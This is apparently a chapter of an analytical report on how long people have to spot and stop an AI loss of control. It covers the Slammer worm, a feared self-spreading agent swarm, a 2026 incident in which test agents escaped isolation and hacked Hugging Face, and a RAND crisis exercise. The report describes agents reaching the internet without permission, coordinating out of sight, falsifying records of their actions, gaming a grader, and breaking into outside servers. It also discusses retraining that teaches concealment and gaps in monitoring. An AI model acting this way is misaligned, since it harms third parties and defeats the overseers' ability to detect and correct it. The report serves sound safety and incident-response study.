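The people who receive an early warning may also explain it away. An AI that tries to copy itself to an outside server might be pursuing a secret goal, or it might have misunderstood its instructions. With weak systems, the cause will usually be a misunderstanding, so engineers will come to expect one. They will then retrain the model and the behaviour will stop, but this could mean either that the model no longer wants to escape or that it has learned to hide that it does. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's retraining teaches Agent-4 to hide its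 aims, and the committee believes the retraining has removed them.

Repeated retraining could make concealment worse, because correcting only the attempts that developers catch rewards the models that hide best. The number of detected incidents would fall whether the models were becoming safer or only better at hiding. Developers could learn more by keeping some detection methods out of training. If those methods also found fewer attempts, it would be more likely that the models had become safer.

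Events in 2026 gave some support to both sides. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) reports that agents began breaking loose inside OpenAI in May and that the company did not disclose this until the end of July. Imperfect systems misbehaved where people could find the evidence, as those who expect early warnings had predicted. But outsiders did not hear of it for more than two months, which is as long as OpenBrain's whole lead over its rival.

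Paul Christiano once expected years of visible disruption before the fastest progress began, but he now doubts that institutions would respond well. In a conversation with Dwarkesh Patel (*Paul Christiano*, 2026), he put the risk of an AI takeover in the next year closer to 10% than to 1%. He thinks the methods for assessing and governing AI risk are probably still too immature for people to recognise that a project is going wrong and respond properly.

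Christiano added that slowing down would be painful even for a developer that noticed a warning. AI companies' security is too weak to protect their models, so if one of them delayed a dangerous system, somebody might steal it or the methods used to build it. The developer could not safely continue, but it also could not be sure that stopping would help. Better protection against theft would make stopping more realistic, but a company needs to build it before the warning comes.

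A company can also decide in advance how it will respond if it catches an attempt. It might commit to stop training any model that tries to copy itself off the company's servers, and to resume only after an outside team has explained why the model did it. Managers would find that rule much easier to accept a year before a release than in the week after a rival overtakes them.

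## Spread through computer networks: the Slammer worm and the feared agent swarm

A rule made a year in advance works only if someone notices the attempt in time to apply it. On 25 January 2003, the Slammer worm, also known as Sapphire, spread around the world before anyone could react. A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another without human help. Slammer involved no AI, but researchers measured its growth closely, so it is a good test of what people can do about a threat that moves at machine speed.

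### Ten minutes in January 2003

Slammer infected computers running Microsoft's SQL Server database software or a smaller version of it. It began spreading shortly before 05:30 UTC on a Saturday. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reconstructs its growth from traffic that reached monitored networks, including an otherwise unused one at the University of Wisconsin. In the first minute, the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds (±1 second). Within ten minutes, the worm had reached more than 90% of the machines it could infect. The researchers counted about 75,000 infected machines and believed the real number was higher.

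Slammer fitted into a single packet of data and did not wait for replies, so an infected machine could send out copies as fast as its internet connection allowed. After about three minutes, infected machines were probing 55 million addresses a second. By then, their traffic had used up the capacity that new copies needed in parts of the internet, which slowed the worm's spread.

At the initial pace, growing from one machine to 75,000 takes 16.2 doublings, or two minutes and 18 seconds. Suppose monitors had noticed the worm on 100 machines instead of 1,000. By the growth formula, they would have gained

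8.5 × log₂(10) ≈ 28 seconds.

That is long enough to read an alert, but not to decide what to do about it.

Many sites responded quickly, blocking the worm's traffic within an hour, about as long as the FAA took to ban take-offs in 2001. The traffic was easy to recognise and used a channel that few important services needed, so blocking it did little harm. But blocking only relieved congestion, because the worm had infected almost every vulnerable machine long before the first block. Even a response ten times as fast, at six minutes, would have come three minutes after the worm reached full strength.

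A one-hour response would have been fast enough against an earlier worm, Code Red, which infected more than 359,000 machines in July 2001 but doubled only every 37 minutes. If defenders had recognised it on 1,000 machines and stopped it an hour later, it would have reached about 3,100, less than 1% of its eventual total. Blocking it would have been a harder decision, though, because Code Red travelled over the same channel as ordinary web pages.

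Some of the same researchers, Staniford, Paxson and Weaver, had already warned in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time* that attackers could rapidly take control of vast numbers of machines. They described a worm that might reach most of its targets in under 15 minutes. Bradner (2003) observed that Slammer spread faster than that, and that the same paper had shown how hard it would be to make automatic defences fast enough. Moore and colleagues concluded that only automatic defences could work. If Slammer had kept up its initial pace, a defence that recognised it when it had infected 1,000 machines would have had 53 seconds before the worm reached 75,000.

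Acting before the worm existed would have been much easier. A security researcher, David Litchfield, discovered the flaw in July 2002, and Microsoft released a patch before the news became public. The owners of those 75,000 machines then had six months in which a routine update would have protected them. Those months are not part of the warning window, because the flaw was not a sign that anyone was attacking.

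### Why ten minutes did not close the window

*Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) describes failures in part of Bank of America's cash-machine network and in the data terminals of an emergency call centre near Seattle. Most of the disruption came from the flood of traffic the worm generated. The worm did nothing else to the computers it infected and existed only in their memory, so restarting a machine removed it. Installing Microsoft's patch kept it from coming back.

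The spread was therefore over before anyone could make a decision, but it never became irreversible. The window closes when a threat has an effect that people cannot undo, however quickly or slowly that happens.

Slammer could easily have done more damage. Nicholas Weaver, one of the researchers, told Space Daily that a slightly larger version "could have erased the hard drives of infected machines". Companies without backups would have lost their data for good but kept their computers. Moore and colleagues describe a quieter version that stops spreading after ten minutes and waits. Defenders would probably have needed hours or days to identify the attack, and might never have found many of the infected machines. This version is closer to a loss of control, because owners who don't know their machines are infected have no reason to clean them.

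Criminals already keep machines in this state in botnets, which are networks of hijacked devices that follow someone else's orders, usually without their owners noticing. *阿莫迪所说的“僵尸网络”到底有多恐怖？* (字母榜, 2026) reports that in March 2026 the United States, Germany and Canada took joint action against four botnets that had infected more than three million devices, mostly cameras, video recorders and Wi-Fi routers. That is 40 times as many machines as Slammer reached. An ordinary botnet needs people to run it, and police can go after them and their servers, but a swarm of AI agents might run itself.

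### When the swarm could arrive and how long it would take

In his June essay on policy, Amodei wrote that serious risks from autonomous AI "may not be far behind" those to cybersecurity. In July, OpenAI agents broke out of a test and attacked another company. Reacting to that intrusion on 12 September, Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more advanced swarm "could be capable of taking over the entire internet" by building a botnet that nobody could easily remove (Franzen 2026, *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’*). He put the potential damage at hundreds of billions of dollars and expected it to grow as AI became more powerful.

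The warning was that a swarm might have this ability in 6 to 12 months, which would be between March and September 2027. It included no estimate of how long a takeover would take once it had begun. Some reports confused the two. Readers could easily take Franzen's full headline, that a swarm could take over the internet "in 6-12 months", to mean that the attack would last that long. *Anthropic CEO calls for immediate slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) applies "as soon as six months from now" to the takeover itself rather than to the ability to carry one out. TechSpot's *Anthropic CEO warns AI botnet swarms could soon take over the internet* (2026) is closer to the original, describing a swarm that could be here in under a year.

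The difference matters for planning a response, because six months is enough to patch software, train staff and agree on who may disconnect which systems. If the ability arrives in March, someone misuses it in June and the spread takes a day, a government that waited for the attack to begin would have one day to respond instead of about three months.

### What the agents can do

In December 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published the best evidence so far on the agents' ability. It had built Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both of those OpenAI models took control of the network's most sensitive part in every completed run, without human help. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. According to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’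 the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times out of 12. Its typical run took much longer than the five hours in that headline. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, gives medians of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

Progress has been fast. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an earlier test network, though AISI recorded only three successes in ten attempts. The network was small and weakly defended.

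The conditions in December favoured the attacker. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards. The network ran automatic protection software, but no person or AI was watching for intruders or trying to remove them. A setup mistake also gave the models better initial access than AISI intended. The network was small, had no real users, and lacked some of the latest patches. However, AISI expects that bigger budgets, better supporting software or a human guide could improve the results.

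Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found some limits in other tests, which used real software and hardware. Astra solved 39% of the challenges rated hard, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none in the top "Elite" category. OpenAI said its preliminary tests of Astra could not rule out "Critical" ability, which includes carrying out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

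These results concern one network at a time, but the length of a takeover depends on how many agents can work at once. Suppose a swarm of 1,000 agents sets out to capture a million networks, and each network takes one agent 15.4 hours. If the swarm cannot get more computing power, each agent must break into 1,000 networks in turn, which takes about 21 months. If every captured network supplies enough computing power for one more agent, the swarm doubles every 15.4 hours and captures a million networks in ten doublings, or 6.4 days.

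| Threat | Doubling time | Time to grow a thousandfold | Gain from detection at a tenth of the size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slammer | 8.5 seconds | 85 seconds | 28 seconds |
| Code Red | 37 minutes | 6 hours | 2 hours |
| Swarm that runs on captured computers | 15.4 hours | 6.4 days | 2 days |

The swarm's figures are illustrative, and the real pace could be faster or slower. Many companies are less well protected than Zero Energy, while the best-protected ones have staff who would fight back. After the first network fell, others with the same flaw would fall much faster because the agents would not have to discover it again. A swarm could also spend weeks finding a flaw and then release an ordinary worm that exploited it at roughly Slammer's speed. Thousands of machines would then be infected before anyone knew there was a flaw to patch.

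### What the security experts doubted

Most of the criticism of Amodei's warning concerned the step from many networks to the whole internet. Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*, collected views from the security industry three days after the essay appeared. Numa Dhamani of the security company iVerify called a complete takeover nearly impossible and very expensive, because the internet is made up of separate networks that use different technology. She thought it more useful to ask what "take over" would mean in practice. Greg Notch of Expel, another security company, found the idea of a malicious swarm "far-fetched" and complained that people can invent any number of plots if they never have to show how one would happen.

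Slammer supports Dhamani's point about variety. It spread fast but could infect only machines running one company's database software, a tiny fraction of the internet. An attacker would need flaws in many kinds of software to take over every machine, but may not need to control them all. Rahul Madduluri of Doppel said that agents could have a global effect by compromising a few widely used software suppliers, and Jack Nelson of Ivanti said that a swarm "does not need to be perfect to be dangerous".

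In September, Sharp (2026) accepted in *Some of All Fears* that anxiety about AI was rational but called the previous ten days of discussion "absurd and irresponsible". The December tests make it harder to dismiss the idea that agents could break into well-protected companies unaided, but they do not affect Dhamani's objection about scale.

Attacks so far have been less dramatic. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that by late September observers had seen record numbers of software patches but no comparable rise in attacks. Two months later, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) did report a rise, but found that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Like Slammer's victims, many of those attacked had presumably not installed an available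 fix.

### What could make a network takeover permanent

An attacker's first advantage would be the number of machines it had infected. Suppose a million machines are infected and a worldwide clean-up reaches 99.9% of them. The remaining thousand could infect the rest again in ten doublings, which would take 85 seconds at Slammer's pace and 6.4 days at the swarm's. Cleaning therefore works only if owners also fix the flaw that let the attacker in. Fixing one flaw was enough against Slammer, which could spread only through that flaw. Agents that can find new flaws might return through another, so defenders would have to keep finding and fixing flaws faster than the agents found them.

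AI helps defenders do this too. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, patched more than a thousand flaws in a single month. But a patch protects a machine only after its owner installs it. Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, argues that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. A hospital could lose a great deal by letting an agent rearrange its network, while an attacker loses little if an agent crashes a stranger's server.

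The shortage of AI chips helps defenders. Cameras and routers can send traffic, but they cannot run a frontier model, and neither can most office computers. Lifland cited this lack of computing power as a reason for an AI not to escape from its developer. It also makes the six-day takeover much less likely than it appears from the arithmetic alone, because most captured networks could not run even one more agent. A swarm might control millions of devices, but the models directing them would have to run on far fewer machines, most of them in data centres whose owners could switch them off.

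Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, told Sabin that an AI swarm's need for models and computing power was "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet". If the attacker uses a commercial model, the company that runs it can watch for the attack and cut off access. AISI's experience shows how quickly an operator can stop agents. In July 2026, agents it was testing took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. AISI's *Incident Report* says the institute contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. The agents were running on AISI's research systems, so its staff could stop them without finding or cleaning anyone else's machines.

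That control is weaker for models that anyone can download, since no company can withdraw them. In the cases Sabin describes, attackers had switched to such models after running into Claude's safeguards. Attackers still have to buy or steal computing power, but they do not have to wait long for downloadable models to catch up with the best ones. In 2025, downloadable models were 6 to 10 months behind in cybersecurity. AISI later found a narrower gap, though it warned that these models might not match the most recent advances as quickly.

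A swarm could also try to take over data centres. If it controlled a cloud company's software, the company's engineers might not be able to remotely shut down the machines it ran on. They could still cut the power on site, as long as they knew which data centre it was in and were willing to stop everything else running there.

Defenders' willingness to block an attack depends on how much people need the infected systems. Blocking Slammer caused almost no disruption. Stopping agents that communicated through ordinary websites, or ran on the same servers as a payment system, would cause far more, and at the extreme a government might have to consider shutting down its country's internet. Defenders also use the internet to distribute patches and coordinate, so shutting it down completely would slow the repair.

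None of these obstacles looks permanent on its own. People would still own the hardware, and could disconnect it, erase it and reinstall the software one network at a time. That might take months and cost hundreds of billions of dollars, which is roughly the damage Amodei fears. Under the definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this would be a loss of control of the "extremely costly" kind. A botnet would be more dangerous as a means to something else, such as earning money, hiding an AI's messages or keeping defenders busy while the AI captured data centres or weapons. Whatever the AI did next would then make the takeover irreversible.

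### Slowing the threat

A fast worm would finish spreading before any committee could meet, so Amodei proposes delaying the ability to create such a worm. "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models," he wrote in September. As the first step of his plan, Anthropic promised to give outside safety evaluators permanent access like that of its own employees, so that they can examine its training and report incidents independently. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the same promise within hours, and Elon Musk also supported a slowdown. Giving evaluators access does not slow development, but they could shorten the detection delay if they know what to look for.

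In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed laws that would go further. They would let the government block risky training and would require a company that had built a much stronger model to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. He still opposes a general pause.

The wait would matter most in an intelligence explosion like the one in *AI 2027*, where Agent-4 finishes designing its successor about two months after researchers find signs of sabotage. Keeping Agent-4 away from that work for 60 to 90 days would lengthen the window from three or four months to five to seven months. The safety team could have used the time to question isolated copies of Agent-4 before the committee voted. The extra time would help much less against an AI that never showed signs of misalignment.

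The waiting period would help against network attacks only indirectly, by delaying the next model and giving companies longer to repair their systems with the help of the current one. It would not slow a worm once someone had released it. It would also not stop a company from testing a dangerous model during the wait, and agents under test caused the July intrusion. Companies may not use the extra time either, since at least 75,000 machines were still exposed to Slammer six months after a free patch was released. The waiting period would achieve more if the law also required operators of important systems to use it, for example by installing critical patches within a fixed number of days.

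David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the industry they are supposed to restrain, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The suspicion has some basis, because Anthropic would be helping to write its own regulations, and a large company can afford risk assessments and resident evaluators more easily than a new competitor can. The waiting period supports the charge less well, because it would most restrict whichever company had the strongest model, often Anthropic itself, and would give its competitors two or three months to catch up.

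The accusation is also about who would profit from the rules, and a company can profit from a correct warning. Congress could reduce this conflict of interest by having a public body such as AISI, rather than the companies, decide when a model counts as "much stronger" and when the wait is over.

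## The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident: when the signs appeared and when people acted

The intrusion that led Amodei to warn about swarms began in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of agents that it meant to keep isolated. Without being told to, the agents reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Agents at OpenAI had been leaving one another unauthorised messages since May. Because the company's servers kept records, the time people took to recognise what was happening can be measured unusually precisely.

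### From the first message to disclosure

Most of the dates come from OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published on 26 August 2026. On 12 May, an agent in a training run needed a file it could not reach, so it left a note on a shared server asking other agents to "upload if found!" OpenAI had intended the agents to work alone, but others found the note and added their own, until they were using the server as a message board.

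| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Left the first message | Nothing |
| 26 May | Reached the internet without permission | Around this date, an OpenAI team saw unauthorised internet access and an agent using the message board |
| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of the shared server | On-call staff investigated an alert and let the test continue |
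| 4–6 July | Overloaded the server until it failed | Responders found the break-in and rebuilt the server |
| 7–8 July | Got back onto the internet and started a new message board | OpenAI restarted its hacking tests |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected the attack and cut off access |
| 16 July | Still active inside OpenAI | Hugging Face disclosed the attack, not knowing whose agents they were |
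| 19 July | Took control of an OpenAI research cluster | An alert led OpenAI to stop the tests |
| 20 July | | The two companies found that they were investigating the same agents |
| 21 July | | OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack |

Three outside researchers from METR and the AI safety group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining what the agents had done. In their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), they counted roughly 1,200 agents on the main message board that followed the July repair. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, copied four private code repositories and collected keys to its databases, cloud accounts and internal messaging. Hugging Face found no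 sign that they had tampered with the public models and datasets on its site.

The agents were trying to get a passing mark. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, some of which may be impossible, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from those 198. Many agents had already found the answers by a shortcut, but they expected a strict examiner to check their methods and reject the answers. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this examiner worked. OpenAI wasn't using one, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

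The outside investigation did not cover the events of May or OpenAI's response, so the evidence of what its staff saw and when comes from the company's own account.

### Measuring the delay

The first message appeared at 17:06 UTC on 12 May, and the alert that ended the tests came at 12:03 on 19 July, so the detection delay was almost 68 days. It would be four days longer if counted from 8 May, when an agent tried and failed to break through to the internet. After the alert, responders took five hours and 34 minutes to begin stopping the tests.

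| What people had to recognise | First sign | Recognition | Action | Detection delay | Response time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents had taken over the shared server | 26 June, 20:15 | 5 July, 19:50 | Replacement running on 6 July, 01:16 | 9 days | 5 h 26 min |
| An intruder was inside Hugging Face | 11 July, 04:38 | By 13 July | Access cut on 13 July | About 2 days, including the response | |
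| Agents were acting outside OpenAI's control | 12 May, 17:06 | 19 July, 12:03 | Tests began to stop at 17:37 | 68 days | 5 h 34 min |
| OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face | 11 July, 04:38 | 20 July | Hugging Face informed on 20 July, the public on 21 July | 9 days | About a day |

If the aim was to keep the agents out of Hugging Face, the window lasted 59 and a half days, from the first message to 04:38 on 11 July, when the agents first extracted private information from its systems. OpenAI missed that deadline by more than eight days, and responding twice as fast would have saved less than three hours. Recognising the signs on 26 May, 27 June or 5 July would have been enough, leaving 45 days, about 13 days and five days respectively.

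The May messages are easier to see as a warning in hindsight, because a note about a missing file doesn't look like the start of an attack. But acting on the warning might have changed the agents as well as their surroundings. The experimental model that led the attack, which OpenAI never intended to release, trained during the weeks when the message board and internet access were available. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates the start of that training to 11 June, 16 days after agents first got online.

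Hugging Face was much quicker. The attack came over a weekend, and the company detected it and shut the agents out within about two days of the first theft. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits an AI system that sorts through security alerts and connects related ones. Staff then used AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 recorded actions in hours instead of days. The commercial models they tried first refused to help because their safeguards could not distinguish investigators from attackers. The team switched to a downloadable model and advises other companies to have one ready in advance.

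Hugging Face also had an easier sign to read, since a stranger running commands on its servers could only be an intruder. The attack had mostly faded before the company cut it off. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped simultaneously, including all eleven that Wijk and colleagues ranked as the most important coordinators. The researchers suspect that some outside process ended those runs, but they do not know what it was. Without that luck, Hugging Face would have faced the attack at full strength for at least another day.

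OpenAI learned who was responsible almost by accident, after it and Hugging Face had each held part of the answer for days. On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face's announcement, OpenAI asked the company, as a worried customer, whether the attackers had reached its data. Three days later, it contacted Hugging Face again about stolen login credentials that its own investigation had found. Hugging Face had already replaced some of them because its attacker had used them, and had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its records.

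### Why people saw the signs and carried on

OpenAI already had AI monitors that read the reasoning of many models in training and of most of its internal coding agents. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) admits that these monitors were not running on the tests that led to the attack. The reasoning they would have read was explicit. One agent looked at the message board, called it "clearly infrastructure hacking" and declined to take part, but nobody was reading the record of its refusal.

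OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and a single agent's record often ran to millions of words or word fragments, so people could not have read all the records themselves. Wijk and colleagues used roughly $400,000 worth of AI assistance to review about 1,300 of them in six days, and they warn that the AI made mistakes they may not have caught.

Even so, staff noticed the signs more than once. The team that saw the message board in late May did not get the news to the leaders who handled July's outage, or at least those leaders did not understand that the board existed or why it mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) highlights a second chance to act on 27 June, when on-call staff traced an alert to the hacking test, saw that agents were using a message board to move through the network, and advised that the test could go on. OpenAI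 has not explained their reasoning, but perhaps hacking looked normal in a test where agents were told to hack.

Responders found a failed server with an intruder's account on it, so in July they removed the shared login, closed the route the agents had used and built a new server, which wiped the message board as a side effect. These repairs addressed a symptom rather than the underlying cause. The hacking tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet at 00:06 on 8 July, less than 47 hours after the new server came online.

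The repair could not have worked for long, because the cause was in the models. During training, agents had earned rewards for solutions they reached by tampering with the systems around them, which made later agents more likely to try the same thing. OpenAI later found that serious cases of unauthorised communication had risen sharply over one of the training runs that produced the main model. A security team looking at a broken server would not have known this, but before the company launched tens of thousands of agents, the team could have found out by restarting a few dozen and reading what they wrote.

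### Five and a half hours on 19 July

On 19 July, responders moved quickly by the standards of most organisations, but the agents were faster. At 14:43, two hours and 40 minutes after the alert, the agents read 956 stored passwords and keys. By 15:59 they controlled the machine that ran their isolated environment, and at 16:48 one of them created an administrator account. At 17:34, three minutes before responders began to stop the tests, an agent solved the problem it was working on.

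Switching off the tests was also only the first step. OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work involving the main model and its close relatives, then found one more copy running on 29 July. It took ten days from the alert to reach the last known copy, even though OpenAI owned all the records and could turn off any machine.

OpenAI has since set a target for its monitors to notify staff within 30 minutes of finding something worrying. The most severe alerts go to someone on duty at any hour, and OpenAI expects responders to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. The company is also building a system that would stop a test when nobody answers an alert, and eventually wants severe cases to trigger an automatic shutdown. If both 30-minute targets had been met on 19 July, staff would have paused the tests by 13:03, an hour and 40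 minutes before the agents read the passwords.

The change in the default may matter more than the speed. On 27 June the staff had a genuine alert and had correctly identified its cause, but they let the test continue because they saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, they would have had to show that the alert was false to continue the test, and they couldn't have because it was genuine. The rule helps only if a person or program has already ranked the alert as severe.

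OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face, ample time for a one-hour response. The estimate may be generous, because the company had already used lessons from this incident to improve its monitoring for such behaviour. It also depends on agents not disguising their reasoning. These agents made little effort to do so, although they went to great lengths to falsify the record of their actions, and about 7% of the records that Wijk and colleagues examined contained successful small trials of this falsification. A more capable AI might learn to disguise its reasoning as well.

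### The incident on a five-level warning scale

Staff might have acted sooner if they had agreed beforehand on how serious each sign was. Intelligence agencies use lists of indicators to decide when scattered observations add up to a threat. In February 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, adapted this method to AI in *AI Loss of Control Risk*. The paper lists seven indicators, including deception, resistance to being shut down and taking resources without permission. It also defines five levels of warning above level 0, which means no signs.

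| Level | What it means | When the incident reached it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Signs only in research or controlled tests | 12 May |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in deployed systems, or several research findings that point to the same indicator | 26 May |
| 3 | Several incidents in deployed systems that follow a consistent pattern | Skipped |
| 4 | Widespread incidents in deployed systems, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment, measurable harm | 11 July |
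| 5 | Control has broken down, corrections do not work, and there is large-scale harm with few ways to contain it | Not reached |

These placements involve some judgement, and level 4 is the hardest to apply. The agents showed three indicators by taking resources without permission, trying to deceive an examiner they believed existed, and coordinating with one another in ways that escaped human control, which the institute counts as a form of manipulation. There was also concealment and measurable harm. But there were no widespread incidents in deployed systems, and the institute does not make clear whether a case must meet every part of the definition. If it must, the attack never rose above level 2, which seems far too low for a break-in at another company. Level 5 would be too high because stopping the tests worked, although the repair two weeks earlier had not.

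The scale doesn't fit the incident well because its middle levels are based on the assumption that danger grows as companies deploy AI. The model behind most of the attack was never going to be released. The problem spread from the laboratory to a real victim within days, without sporadic incidents among customers in between.

People also can't assign a level to evidence they haven't put together. On 5 July, the leaders who did not know about the message board would probably have seen an ordinary break-in, which the scale doesn't cover. The institute hopes organisations will agree on a response to each level before they reach it. At OpenAI, an agreement to pause at level 2 would have helped only if the team that saw the signs in May had been responsible for declaring the level.

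### The Medicare portal and a German wiki

In other cases that year, the people affected waited even longer to hear. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent got into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the agent opened public and non-public files. OpenAI told the Australian government on 10 September, according to *OpenAI Breached Australia's Government Health Portal, PM Albanese Calls It 'Unacceptable'* (Kanchwala, 2026). That was 72 to 101 days after the breach, depending on the day in June it occurred. The company said that the agent had seen only aggregate figures and file names, not patient records.

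Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken too long to reveal the breach (ABC News, *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese*, 2026). His government then took about two weeks to tell the public. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes delays in Canberra, based on officials' emails and text messages.

A company may also recognize a problem well before disclosing it. Earlier in the year, a swarm of OpenAI agents had taken over a German wiki. Nolan (2026) writes that OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters reported it in September, and that unnamed employees told Reuters they had known about the swarm for weeks. Outsiders therefore can't assume that they will be able to start responding when the company recognizes a problem.

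These delays come from incidents that somebody eventually found. If others remain undiscovered, the longest delays are missing from the record.

### Useful practice or a failed test

None of these incidents came close to a takeover. Hugging Face and OpenAI could replace stolen keys and rebuild their machines. The main harm they could not undo was the copying of private data, some of which the agents had placed on public pages. The agents were trying to pass a test and had no plan to gain lasting power. The 68 days therefore measure a delay, but they do not show how long the window would be in a takeover.

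One reading is that the world was lucky to get its practice from a reversible attack by systems like these, because the agents got in one another's way, worried about an examiner that did not exist, and left a detailed account of what they were doing. OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot". It paused part of the training of its newest models, put its largest planned training run on hold, moved staff to safety work, and let outsiders read more than a thousand unedited records. If the company learns to monitor its tests, it will be better prepared for an attack it cannot reverse.

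On the other reading, OpenAI failed an easy test. The agents wrote in English, on the company's own server, about things they knew they should not be doing. Staff saw some of the evidence in May, June and early July, and each time work continued or soon resumed. A more capable AI would leave fewer signs, and its developers would be under at least as much pressure to carry on. On this view, the new monitors mainly prepare the company for another attack by agents that write out their reasoning.

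The evidence on detection favours the second reading, since more obvious signs are hard to imagine. The first is more convincing about response, because OpenAI stopped the tests less than a day after it understood the problem and has since replaced a judgement call with a rule. It is still unclear whether OpenAI also recognises problems sooner. It told Australia about the Medicare breach 51 days after disclosing the attack on Hugging Face, which is slow for a company on alert. But if staff found that breach by searching old records because of the July attack, then the attack helped OpenAI detect an earlier problem.

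Outsiders could settle the question if companies published, for every incident, when the first sign appeared, when somebody understood it and when the activity stopped. Rosenbacke and colleagues have already asked laboratories to record the gap between the first two. OpenAI's technical report gives all three times for the Hugging Face attack, but only because the attack had a victim that noticed it.

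## RAND's emergency exercise and the last-resort ways to stop a rogue AI

Hugging Face shut the intruders out in July 2026 but took another week to learn whose agents they were. In an emergency exercise run by the RAND Corporation, an American policy research organisation, the US government faces the same uncertainty for a week, but the attack is far larger and has already killed people. RAND ran the exercise four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports what the players wanted to do and what they lacked.

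### The robot insurgency

In each two-hour run, 11 to 14 people played the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president in a crisis. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former government officials, including former deputy secretaries, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. One group consisted entirely of officials, while another had one official and nine junior analysts.

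In the first turn, someone has attacked self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power networks across the United States. Twenty-six people are dead in Los Angeles, and other countries report similar attacks. Nobody knows who is responsible, but the players must still advise the president. The second turn is set a week later. Investigators have found that AI agents acting on their own carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and begun taking over factories, and they do not communicate with anyone.

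The players' advice depended mainly on who they thought had attacked. If they blamed China, they saw an act of war and wanted to deter further moves, for instance against Taiwan. If they blamed terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If they blamed a rogue AI, they wanted China's help immediately to lock down networks. A government could hardly mobilise against China while asking it for close cooperation, so a wrong guess would do more harm than the time spent identifying the attacker.

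Some measures made sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating suspect data centres and protecting military communications. But the players doubted that the government could shut down dangerous machines on a large scale. It would need to know which machines were in use, which were most vulnerable and which companies could switch them off, and many of those companies would be foreign. When the players wanted a list of infrastructure to protect, they fell back on the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors.

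By the second turn, every plan required quick coordination with companies and other countries. Players in one run pointed out that the agents had probably compromised the telephone and data networks needed for this. All four groups wanted a back channel to China that had existed before the crisis. Two groups discussed what to tell the public and could not agree. Some players wanted civilians to help, perhaps by destroying dangerous machines, while others feared civilians would wreck equipment needed for the recovery.

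### What the exercise can show

The exercise did not measure how long any of this would take. RAND scripted the week that passes between turns, and the players learn the attacker's identity at a fixed point whatever they do. Nobody worked out whether the players' plans would have stopped the agents. The exercise is better evidence of what officials would ask for in a crisis, since four different groups had many of the same questions and could answer few of them. RAND plans to repeat it with players who can identify the attacker quickly, which would show whether that changes their choices.

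The week between turns could easily be too long. If the agents doubled every 15.4 hours, like the illustrative swarm that runs on captured computers, their number would grow about 1,900-fold in that time. Many players thought it might be nearly impossible to respond effectively to a rogue AI once it had spread as far as the scenario described. So the point of no return might have come while the players were still deciding whether to prepare for a war with China.

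### When to declare an emergency

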